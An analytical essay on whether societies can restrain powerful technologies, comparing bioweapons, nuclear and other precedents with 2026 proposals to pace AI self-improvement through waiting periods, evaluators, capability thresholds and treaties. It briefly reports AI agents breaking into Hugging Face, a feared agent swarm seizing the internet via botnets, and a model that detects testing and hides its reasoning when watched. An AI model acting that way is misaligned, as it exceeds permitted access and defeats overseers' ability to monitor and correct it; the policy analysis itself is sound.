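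Scientists have mostly refrained from creating gene-edited babies, even though many laboratories have the skills and He Jiankui's experiment became public only after the twin girls were born. Parents at risk of passing on a genetic disease have a good alternative, because fertility clinics can usually test several embryos and choose one without the disease. Governments also have little to gain, since an edited child takes two decades to grow up.

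But one of the main arguments for the ban is getting weaker. Editing used to carry a high risk of large, unintended changes to an embryo's DNA. A newer method, base editing, changes a single letter of DNA at a time. In 2026, two research teams that tried it on human embryos found less damage to the chromosomes, although it still missed some cells and altered some genes by accident. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three startups that have considered using edited embryos in pregnancies. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that the founder of one successor company hopes to persuade Congress to lift the American ban. The bioethicist Alta Charo fears that clinics in countries with looser rules will attract customers from abroad.

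A ban justified on safety grounds will weaken as the technology improves. The same could happen to a pause in AI development meant to last until the technology is safe, since companies would have a strong incentive to say that AI is safe.

Restraint over human cloning has held better. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep in 1996, and a Chinese team announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Many countries ban reproductive cloning, and nobody has shown that they have cloned a child. But no army or company needs a cloned baby, so this is a poor test of whether people can refuse something that gives them an advantage.

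### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and 188 states have joined. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that nobody documented a biological attack by one state on another in the following fifty years. The treaty has no provisions for verification, partly because biological weapons programmes are hard to identify.

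The Soviet Union exploited this by joining the treaty while secretly expanding its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but had little proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

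The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty. It lost little, because germs are slow and unpredictable weapons and it already had nuclear ones. A rival carried on, as Vinge would have predicted, but it gained no obvious advantage, and the United States did not restart its programme.

The convention has so far stopped states from using biological weapons, but for 17 years it failed to stop one of the two countries that mattered most from developing them. That failure is more relevant to an intelligence explosion because, unlike a stockpile of germs, an AI system can help build its successor even if the company that has it keeps it to itself.

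### Nuclear weapons and nuclear tests

Few people doubt that nuclear weapons give their owners an advantage. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but today only nine do. Borretti notes that Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia once wanted the bomb. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them.

Many countries could rely on a nuclear-armed ally's promise to protect them instead of building their own bomb. Cheating was also fairly easy to detect, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants to produce and which inspectors can measure. The inspections were far from perfect. Iraq hid a large programme until its defeat in 1991, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then tested a bomb in 2006.

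The countries that already had the bomb showed much less restraint, and built tens of thousands of warheads before they agreed to deep cuts. The Baruch Plan of 1946 was an early attempt to prevent this. The United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority, but it would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, cites the argument that rivals are unlikely to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

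The history of nuclear proliferation is good evidence that most states can refuse a powerful weapon, but not that all of them can. Nine nuclear powers are still much better than 25 if the worry is nuclear war, but a single project might be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

Limits on nuclear tests have depended on what other countries can detect. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where other countries could easily notice an explosion. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on the inspections needed to tell small explosions from earthquakes. Most of the nuclear tests in history took place after that treaty, nearly all of them underground. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did much less to slow the development of weapons.

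A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never come into force, yet only North Korea is known to have tested a bomb in the first quarter of this century. By then the older nuclear powers could check their weapons with computer simulations and data from earlier tests instead of testing them.

### Weather as a weapon

From 1967 to 1972 the United States seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam, hoping that rain would wash out enemy supply roads. After journalists exposed the operation, governments negotiated a convention banning hostile changes to the environment with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". It opened for signature in 1977, and nobody is known to have broken it.

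Violations would be hard to prove, but the convention has probably held because states gave up so little. Bombs destroyed roads more reliably than rain did. Still, governments agreed to the limit before anyone had built an industry or an army around the technology, which is no longer possible for AI.

### A ban that failed

From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to keep its new industrial machinery to itself by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export machines. People smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and Britain eventually repealed the bans as futile. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) treats this as one of the closest precedents for AI, because very few other technologies have promised such large gains in output.

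However, Britain was using the machines as fast as it could while trying to stop others from doing the same, so it was not holding the technology back. Foreign manufacturers had not agreed to any limit, and they gained from every machine they obtained. The case is therefore a better precedent for American controls on chip exports than for an agreement in which rivals all accept the same limit. It does show how easily methods spread once thousands of people know them.

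### How self-improving AI compares

The table gives rough answers to the five questions for the main cases and for AI that builds its own successors.

| | Advantage | Who could build it | Could outsiders see violations? | Substitutes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A few months' research | A small field | Mostly through rumours | Artificial genes | Short delay, as intended |
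| Embryo editing | Small so far | Many laboratories | Rarely | Embryo testing | Mostly held, now weakening |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Many states | Rarely | Nuclear weapons | No known attacks by states, but secret development |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | Dozens of states | Fairly often | An ally's protection | Spread slowed |
| Weather weapons | Very small | A few states | Rarely | Ordinary weapons | Held |
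| Self-improving AI | Probably enormous | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Large training runs, yes; research, rarely | Narrower AI, in part | Not yet known |

The main advantage in trying to hold back AI is that few groups can build it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, and that a small number of factories make virtually all of the most advanced ones. Data centres of that size are about as hard to hide as uranium plants. Rivals that distrust each other can still accept intrusive checks, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed in the START treaties to inspections of each other's nuclear sites.

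A trained model is much harder to control than the chips used to train it. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. South Africa could let inspectors account for its uranium, but nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy of a model is gone. Preventing people from training a dangerous model is therefore far easier than taking it away from them afterwards.

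The number of chips needed to reach a given capability also keeps falling as methods improve. Estimates of the reduction in compute range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. 100 chips would be enough a little over six years from now at the slower rate, or less than two years from now at the faster rate. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job, because physics sets a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium for a bomb.

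A lasting limit would therefore have to cover research as well, and in this respect AI looks more like biology, because a team can test a better training method in an ordinary office on a modest number of chips. Governments have restricted research before. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites American precedents such as the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 and the doctrine that some nuclear knowledge is "born secret". But in 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

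Barnett sees some hope in the small number of people who can advance the frontier, since a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project would no longer need to recruit these people. Limits on research are therefore most practical before an intelligence explosion begins, when there is also the least evidence that they are needed.

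#### Money and substitutes

Commercial value is the strongest reason to expect AI to differ from the technologies that people gave up. A commenter on the LessWrong post *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that policymakers could restrict nuclear power because its profits were slow to arrive. A company can train and sell an AI system within a year and might break even a few years later, so a limit on AI takes money from people who already expect it.

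*Explosive growth from AI automation* concludes that AI regulation will probably resemble nuclear arms control, which is real but imperfect, rather than the much tighter regulation of nuclear energy. It argues that AI could in principle reach human-level intelligence with very little energy and data, because human brains do. If AI came to need that little, enforcing a limit would eventually require watching almost everyone. The paper therefore considers regulation unlikely to prevent explosive economic growth, but accepts that regulation might delay it. Prevention here means keeping growth near its historical rate for several decades.

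Substitutes could also make restraint easier to accept. Genentech accepted the rules on natural genes partly because it had another way to make insulin. If a limit covered only general systems that can automate AI research, companies could still sell existing models and build specialised ones for medicine or engineering, which might preserve much of AI's commercial value. These substitutes would do less to reassure military leaders who think a rival is secretly building a superintelligence.

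### What a few cases can prove

AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching for likely examples. That is a sensible way to find out whether restraint ever happens, but it cannot show how often. Suppose there are six genuine cases. If people have faced ten temptations of this kind, they resisted 60 percent of them. If they have faced a thousand, they resisted 0.6 percent. Nobody has counted. (The bias could also run the other way, since a technology that people abandoned early may leave little trace.)

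Another objection is that the forgone technologies were often not worth much. This is a good reason to discount cloning and weather weapons as precedents, but not nuclear weapons. The objection that some technologies were only delayed applies to recombinant DNA, and may yet apply to embryo editing. It weakens the case that an intelligence explosion can be prevented, but not the case that one can be postponed.

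Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons refutes the claim that nobody ever turns down a competitive advantage. But Vinge needs only the weaker claim that *somebody* will take the advantage, and the weapons cases mostly fit it. Nine states built nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union developed banned biological weapons. Geoengineering may be the best counterexample to the weaker claim, since it could be worth trillions, a single large country could probably attempt it, and nobody has done it on a global scale. However, much of the benefit would go to other countries, so a country that refuses it does not fall behind.

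These cases show that restraint can survive competition, but not that it is likely for AI. Showing that would take a case in which a technology offered an enormous advantage and had no good substitute, at least two determined rivals were competing, and everyone still held back for decades. None of the cases here meets all of those conditions.

### Whether societies regulate runaway trends

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist and forecaster Modis suggests that restraint may not require a deliberate decision. He argues that societies tend to curb runaway trends before they become disastrous. In the United States, deaths from car accidents rose steeply until the mid-1920s, when they reached about 24 per 100,000 people a year. They then stayed near that level for some sixty years, although the number of cars kept growing. A rise in deaths in the late 1960s provoked a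 public outcry, and seat belts became mandatory.

Modis sees the same pattern in nuclear energy, which spread much faster in the 1970s than coal, oil or gas had before it. He thinks environmentalists were reacting to that excessive speed, whatever they believed they were doing. He also says that if the consumer advocate Ralph Nader had not campaigned for safer cars, someone else would have. Modis thus expects that someone will always object to the technology, while Vinge expects that someone will always build it.

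His evidence is weak. Four trends that levelled off do not show that societies have a general ability to make trends level off, and he never explains how the mechanism works. Fitting curves to past growth has also misled him. He forecast that internet use outside the United States and the European Union would rise from 18 percent of people to a ceiling of 33 percent in ten years, before a possible later wave of growth. The share is now well over half.

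Rapid change can provoke resistance. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 helped persuade the head of Anthropic to call for a slowdown, much as road deaths led to seat belts. But drivers and lawmakers had decades of accidents to learn from, and no single crash could stop them from learning. An intelligence explosion might allow only a few warnings, perhaps only months apart.

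## Limits on the speed of self-improvement within companies and in law

Pacing is meant to lengthen the time between one warning and the next, which an intelligence explosion might cut to only months. Companies would keep building better models, but each model would have to wait or pass a test before it helped build the next one. For years the calls to slow down came mostly from outside the industry, but in 2026 they also came from the people building the models.

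### The employees' letter

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, put the number above 1,300. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

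The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down, which someone can support without thinking a slowdown is necessary yet. Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said people must coordinate to slow down if they are to survive, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

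Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, find three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that being able to slow it down is a good way to deal with the risk. The signatures are fairly good evidence for the first two, since many signatories work with unreleased models. They are much weaker evidence for the third, because people can know how to build a model without knowing whether a speed limit would work.

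### Embedded evaluators

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could barely act in the world or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought current models could teach researchers a lot about what goes wrong. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

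The first step of Amodei's plan was to let outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, with roughly the access an employee has. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. The evaluators would report incidents and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his claim that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. Outlook India reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI would also let evaluators in.

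A company that would slow down if its rivals did needs a way to know that they have. Embedded evaluators can provide this, although they do not slow anything by themselves. Amodei's second step, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, depends on such verification. He warned that some of that coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition authorities may treat an agreement between competitors to hold back a product as a cartel. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards immediately.

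Evaluators have had less access than Amodei promised. Thezvi calls the commitment excellent but says companies are not giving full employee-like access, because even a company with no misconduct to hide has trade secrets to protect. This problem will probably get worse as AI does more of the research, since the methods evaluators most need to see will also be the ones rivals most want to copy.

### How a waiting period slows the loop

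In November Amodei published a second essay, which proposed five principles for legislation. The one that acts most directly on the feedback loop is a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for its own models as an experiment, exempting safety work.

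Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The comparison is good because reactors also depend on delay. In a uranium reactor, less than 1 percent of the neutrons come out some seconds after the rest. Without them, the reaction could grow too quickly for any operator to correct.

The effect of a wait depends on how long the rest of the cycle takes. If each new model is m times as capable as the last, takes T days to develop and then has to wait w days, capability grows in a year by a factor of

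m^(365 / (T + w))

Suppose each cycle of self-improvement multiplies capability by 1.5 and takes 120 days. Capability then grows about 3.4-fold a year. Adding a 14-day wait to each cycle lowers this to about 3.0-fold, a 60-day wait to about 2.3-fold and a 90-day wait to about 2.0-fold. If AI had already cut the cycle to 30 days, capability would grow about 139-fold a year without a wait, but only about 5-fold with a 60-day wait.

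These figures are an upper bound on how much a wait can slow progress, because they assume that research stops during the wait. The company would actually continue research with its older models. If each model does research at two-thirds the speed of its successor, then in the 120-day cycle the older model does 40 days' worth of the new model's work during a 60-day wait. The company therefore loses only 20 days. The table compares the two assumptions.

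| Wait | 120-day cycle, research stops | 120-day cycle, older models continue | 30-day cycle, research stops | 30-day cycle, older models continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4-fold | 3.4-fold | 139-fold | 139-fold |
| 14 days | 3.0-fold | 3.3-fold | 29-fold | 71-fold |
| 60 days | 2.3-fold | 2.9-fold | 5-fold | 21-fold |
| 90 days | 2.0-fold | 2.7-fold | 3.4-fold | 14-fold |

A rule that burdened companies little at roughly today's speeds would take effect mostly if the self-improvement loop became fast, which is the situation people fear. But 14-fold growth in a year is still alarming, and the older models would fall less far behind if chips rather than researchers were the main bottleneck.

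A fixed wait would also rule out a singularity in the mathematical sense, according to Ord's result about generation times. With a 60-day wait, research done in any 60-day period would rely only on models that existed before the period began, so a gain could not feed back into itself during that period.

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of these waits with its own, much more detailed model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the explosion, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. The second is presumably delayed more because more generations of AI, each with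 its own wait, come before it.

Lifland stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. He also generously assumed that the longer wait would apply to every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei proposed it only for significantly more capable models. If the group is right that automated research will probably arrive in 2027, two extra months would be useful but would not change anyone's basic situation.

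### Why six weeks of delay became two or three days

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which got more attention than the 14-day wait. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as calling the delay "substantial" on the grounds that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

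The main reason is that the company's research continues between November and January. Its staff and existing models can look for better training methods, and it could run experiments on the chips set aside for the training run. When the run starts, the company can use whatever they have found.

During a delay, the company loses some of the new model's help. Suppose, for illustration, that the new model would make research 10 percent faster than the existing models do. If it arrives six weeks late, the company does 42 days of research at the old speed and loses about four days of progress. Better training methods found during the delay would make up for some of that loss. This example covers only one delay, whereas a waiting period applies to every new model.

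The purpose was partly to slow capabilities, but Anthropic said it also needed the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, with more than 100 others to follow, and that it fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Moving that many people could matter more than the date of the training run, because it adds to safety research and, if the staff come from capabilities teams, slows the work that drives the self-improvement loop.

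### OpenAI's limits on capability

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable AI becomes rather than how soon companies may use it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, they think humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI if it went too far beyond their understanding. They say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to build it.

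The proposed limit would rise as safety techniques improved and as people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would concern whether people can still supervise what the models do.

This limit resembles the pacing policy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms keep capability within what safety research can handle. It could be much stricter than a waiting period. If safety research stalled for two years, a strict limit would freeze capability for those two years, far longer than a 90-day wait. But if companies could easily satisfy the safeguard test, the limit would have no effect.

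#### Measuring capability with perplexity

Pachocki had presented the idea of thresholds on November 22, together with a way to measure them. OpenAI would use perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text, alongside other tests. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each word that actually comes next, and there are N words, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. The measure is attractive because it changes fairly smoothly as models improve and nobody has to mark the answers. OpenAI describes it as its closest approximation to a model's IQ, and has promised to publish its own figures even though they are commercially sensitive.

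Pachocki admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, partly because models break text into pieces differently. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of 1 in 16. One treats the word as a single piece and has a perplexity of 16. The other splits it into two pieces, gives each a probability of 1 in 4, and has a perplexity of 4, though both predict the word equally well. Researchers can correct for this by scoring whole words or characters, but they would also have to agree on the text and make sure that no model had been trained on it.

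His more serious admission is that perplexity misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company might therefore stay below a perplexity threshold while turning the same underlying model into a much better researcher. Any limit meant to restrain an intelligence explosion would need to rely heavily on the other tests.

#### Who sets the threshold

Amodei's fifth principle also uses capability thresholds. He wants to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain levels without corresponding improvements in safety and security. He welcomed OpenAI's perplexity measure as a step towards a common scale. The main difference is that he wants a government agency to set the thresholds and the law to enforce them, while OpenAI relies on an agreement between companies. Neither has said where the first threshold should be. Diario TI notes that OpenAI has not said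 who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

Lifland would rather limit the compute that companies may spend on AI research than block individual models, because people will dispute any decision to block a model until they can assess risk better. Officials can count chips without agreeing on what makes a model safe. But they would have to tighten the limit as software improved.

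### What someone would have to check

Outsiders currently cannot confirm most of what Anthropic has done. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for the training run or will see the day it starts. The article accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. But that also means the delay was already under way when Amodei announced it as a safety measure.

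A legal waiting period would raise harder questions than the date of one training run.

A 60-day ban would have to specify when the 60 days start. A company usually spends weeks or months refining a model after pretraining, so if the period began at the end of pretraining, the company might spend all of it on work it had to do anyway, and the ban would not delay it. Starting the period when the model is ready for use would avoid this, but companies often use unfinished versions internally, so the ban would have to cover those versions too.

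The rule must also define "significantly greater capabilities". If it applied to any model at least 20 percent more capable than the one before, a company could divide a 50 percent gain into four steps of about 11 percent each and never have to wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a waiting period. The model produced by the second step would then be about 22 percent more capable than that one and would trigger the rule.

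Someone also has to establish which model did the research. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, so no evaluator could trace it all by hand. Checking permissions would be much easier. A company could block its capabilities researchers from using the new model, and an evaluator could inspect that block and test whether it worked. An evaluator with employee-like access could do this better than an auditor who visited once a year.

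The exemption for safety work may be the largest loophole. A training method that makes a model follow complicated instructions more faithfully improves safety but also makes the model a better researcher. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety work. An outside evaluator would be better placed to decide, although two honest evaluators might disagree about projects that belong in both categories.

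#### Testing whether a model is safe

Capability thresholds require evidence that a model's safeguards work, and that evidence is getting harder to obtain. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's Astra model. Astra detected that it was being tested about half the time, so its good behaviour may not show how it behaves elsewhere. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less.

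A fixed waiting period avoids some of this trouble because it applies whether or not anyone can prove that the model is safe. But the wait is useful only if evaluators can learn something during it. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, which would fit inside a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. That study examined a whole company's pace of development rather than one model's safety, so it is a rough guide at best. Still, it suggests that 14 days is too short for outsiders to investigate thoroughly.

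### What the accord and the state laws require

No American rule yet limits how soon a company may use a new model to build the next. Six companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that they have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Amodei considers the accord's approach similar to his embedded evaluators. If a speed limit were adopted, the auditors could check compliance with it too.

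Three states have gone further in making safety rules compulsory. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), California's SB 53 makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, while New York's RAISE Act allows only 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The California law has been in force since January 2026, and the New York law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). If the AI Futures Project is right, AI research may already be fully automated by then.

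Anthropic supported all three laws, but by June Amodei had decided that transparency was no longer enough. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the company's proposed federal rules, under which an agency could block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks. Outside experts would have to test models in four areas, including automated AI research.

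A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would turn much of the California and New York approach into federal law and add an emergency power to shut systems down. Thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, worries that it would permanently bar states from making their own rules and leave enforcement to a single Commerce Department official, so that nobody else could enforce the law if that official had no interest in doing so. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

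Companies can also game laws that rely on company documents. Thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping a separate safety policy. He doubts anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. This is a reason for a speed limit to require access to a company's systems as well as its documents.

### Who gains, and who decides

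According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that rules written for companies with large legal teams let those companies shape the rules and keep competitors out. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic is asking Congress to impose on everyone a longer version of something it has already tried, and a company will naturally prefer rules it knows it can live with.

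But a waiting period could also weaken the leaders' position. Anthropic's own rule covers only models that advance the frontier. Under a law written the same way, the leading company would have to wait, while the companies behind it could use their best models freely and would tend to catch up.

The proposed federal rules would also exempt small companies. They would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Even if compliance cost $20 million a year, it would add only 2 percent to a challenger's $1 billion research budget. I think the objection is stronger against vague rules, which help companies with good lawyers and friends in government, than against a fixed wait.

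Le Pogam also complained, according to Freedom Bunker, that Amodei says a lot about making AI behave well but nothing about ensuring that regulators behave well. A government might block a model to punish the company behind it for a political disagreement, or exempt a company it liked. Amodei's answer is that decisions to block models should follow a well-defined process, so that they are neither arbitrary nor secret. Lifland accepts that there are "many huge problems" with giving governments this power, but still thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

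Officials need much less discretion to enforce a waiting period than to decide whether a risk is unacceptable. They have to determine whether a model is covered and whether 60 days have passed, and a court can review both. The power to extend the wait gives them more discretion. An agency could turn 60 days into an indefinite ban through repeated extensions, unless the law set a maximum and required the agency to give reasons.

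In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues treat misuse by regulators as a reason to prepare carefully before imposing limits. They would start by giving the government a better view of automated AI research and the expertise to understand it. Officials would then specify when such research becomes severely dangerous, and push companies that pass that point to move resources into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. Their approach makes a badly designed rule less likely, but it depends on the government noticing in time that the threshold has been reached.

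### What people would lose

Slower AI development would probably delay new medicines, and some people would die who would otherwise have lived. Amodei wrote in September that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

How much people would lose depends on what the rule restricts. If a company only had to wait before using a new model to build more capable AI, it could still sell the model, and hospitals and laboratories could use it. A rule that delayed releases would deprive the public of more and do less to slow self-improvement. Rodriguez adds that people have barely begun to exploit existing models, and could go on finding uses for them even if nobody built anything stronger.

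If a 60-day wait means that AI able to do nearly all white-collar work arrives several months later, its benefits will be delayed too, including anything it might discover. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mainly on how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure. Someone who puts that chance at one in a million should oppose the delay, while someone who puts it at 10 percent and thinks a few months of safety research would reduce it to 9 percent should probably support it.

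Slowing down could also let China gain ground on the United States, although ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that limits on compute or automated research would probably not erase the whole American lead.

### Whether the limits are too weak

Many critics say these proposals would slow AI too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that, after Amodei's November essay, Representative Greg Casar called for banning AI too powerful for humans to control, and AI safety experts argued that the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than two to five months, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to align a superintelligence.

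Voluntary limits are weaker still, because they bind only the company that adopts them, so Google can continue while Anthropic waits. Google released four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and one of its executives said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

Still, companies and governments can learn from a weak limit. Anthropic's 14-day block may show which teams ask for exemptions, whether staff find ways around it, and how much evaluators can learn in two weeks. Lifland values the experiment partly for this reason. Nobody has tried such a rule before, and working out the details for the first time during an intelligence explosion would be much harder.

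An agency could also lengthen the waiting period as development gets faster. Suppose it wants to hold growth to twofold a year in the example above, where each cycle multiplies capability by 1.5. If research stops during the wait, development and waiting together must take about 214 days. If development takes 120 days, the wait must be 94 days, close to the top of Amodei's range. If AI cuts development to 30 days, the wait must rise to 184 days. It must be longer still if older models keep working during the wait or if each new model brings a larger gain. The agency would therefore need accurate figures and the power to double the wait within months, and Le Pogam does not want officials to have that kind of discretion.

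## A halt by international agreement

A waiting period slows the use of new models in research but lets companies keep building them. Some people want governments to agree to ban building the most dangerous systems, at least for some years. Vinge argued that a ban only helps those it doesn't cover, so these proposals try to cover everyone, starting with the United States and China.

### What the proposals would forbid

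In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario with a better ending. *AI 2040* calls the scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers don't think people can avoid superintelligence altogether, but do think they can slow it down until the world is ready. The researchers agree with Vinge on the first point.

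The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a stricter and probably longer halt, and has drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Aguirre, who argued in *Keep the Future Human* for building tools instead of autonomous general agents, would make such agents illegal. An October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calls for a ban on superintelligence.

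| | What it forbids | For how long | Who enforces it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Intelligence explosions, and at first all new training | About ten years | Each government regulates its own companies while the others check | Confidence that AI is aligned |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs, and research towards superintelligence | Possibly decades | A council led by the United States and China | Years of success in alignment research and agreement that the methods work |
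| Aguirre | AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once | No fixed term | National laws, backed by international agreement | Strong evidence that people can control such AI |
| The 2025 statement | Superintelligence | No fixed term | Left open | Scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support |

Under Plan A, countries first declare their chips and halt all new training while they negotiate, according to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, an unofficial guide to the plan. When training resumes, companies must publish their methods, though they keep their models' weights private. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario, says the two governments set a ceiling on capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts, confine it to guarded data centres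 and use it for alignment research. If alignment is still unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely, Kokotajlo said in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

MIRI's treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could retrain one with more than 10²³ calculations.

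Aguirre would allow a thousand times as much training, up to 10²⁷ calculations, but would also bar anyone from running a model faster than 10²⁰ calculations a second. That is roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips commonly used as a unit of AI compute. If officials counted all the copies of a model together, the speed limit would also restrict how much research AI could do.

Plan A and the MIRI treaty differ mainly over what to do with the time they gain. Plan A argues that a complete halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and proposes using more capable AI to work on the alignment problem before that happens. MIRI replies that such AI may be unable to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to work on it. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could finish in a decade. He thinks a billion human-level AI researchers might need only a few years, but only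 if they were already aligned, and MIRI doubts they would be.

### How each side could check the other

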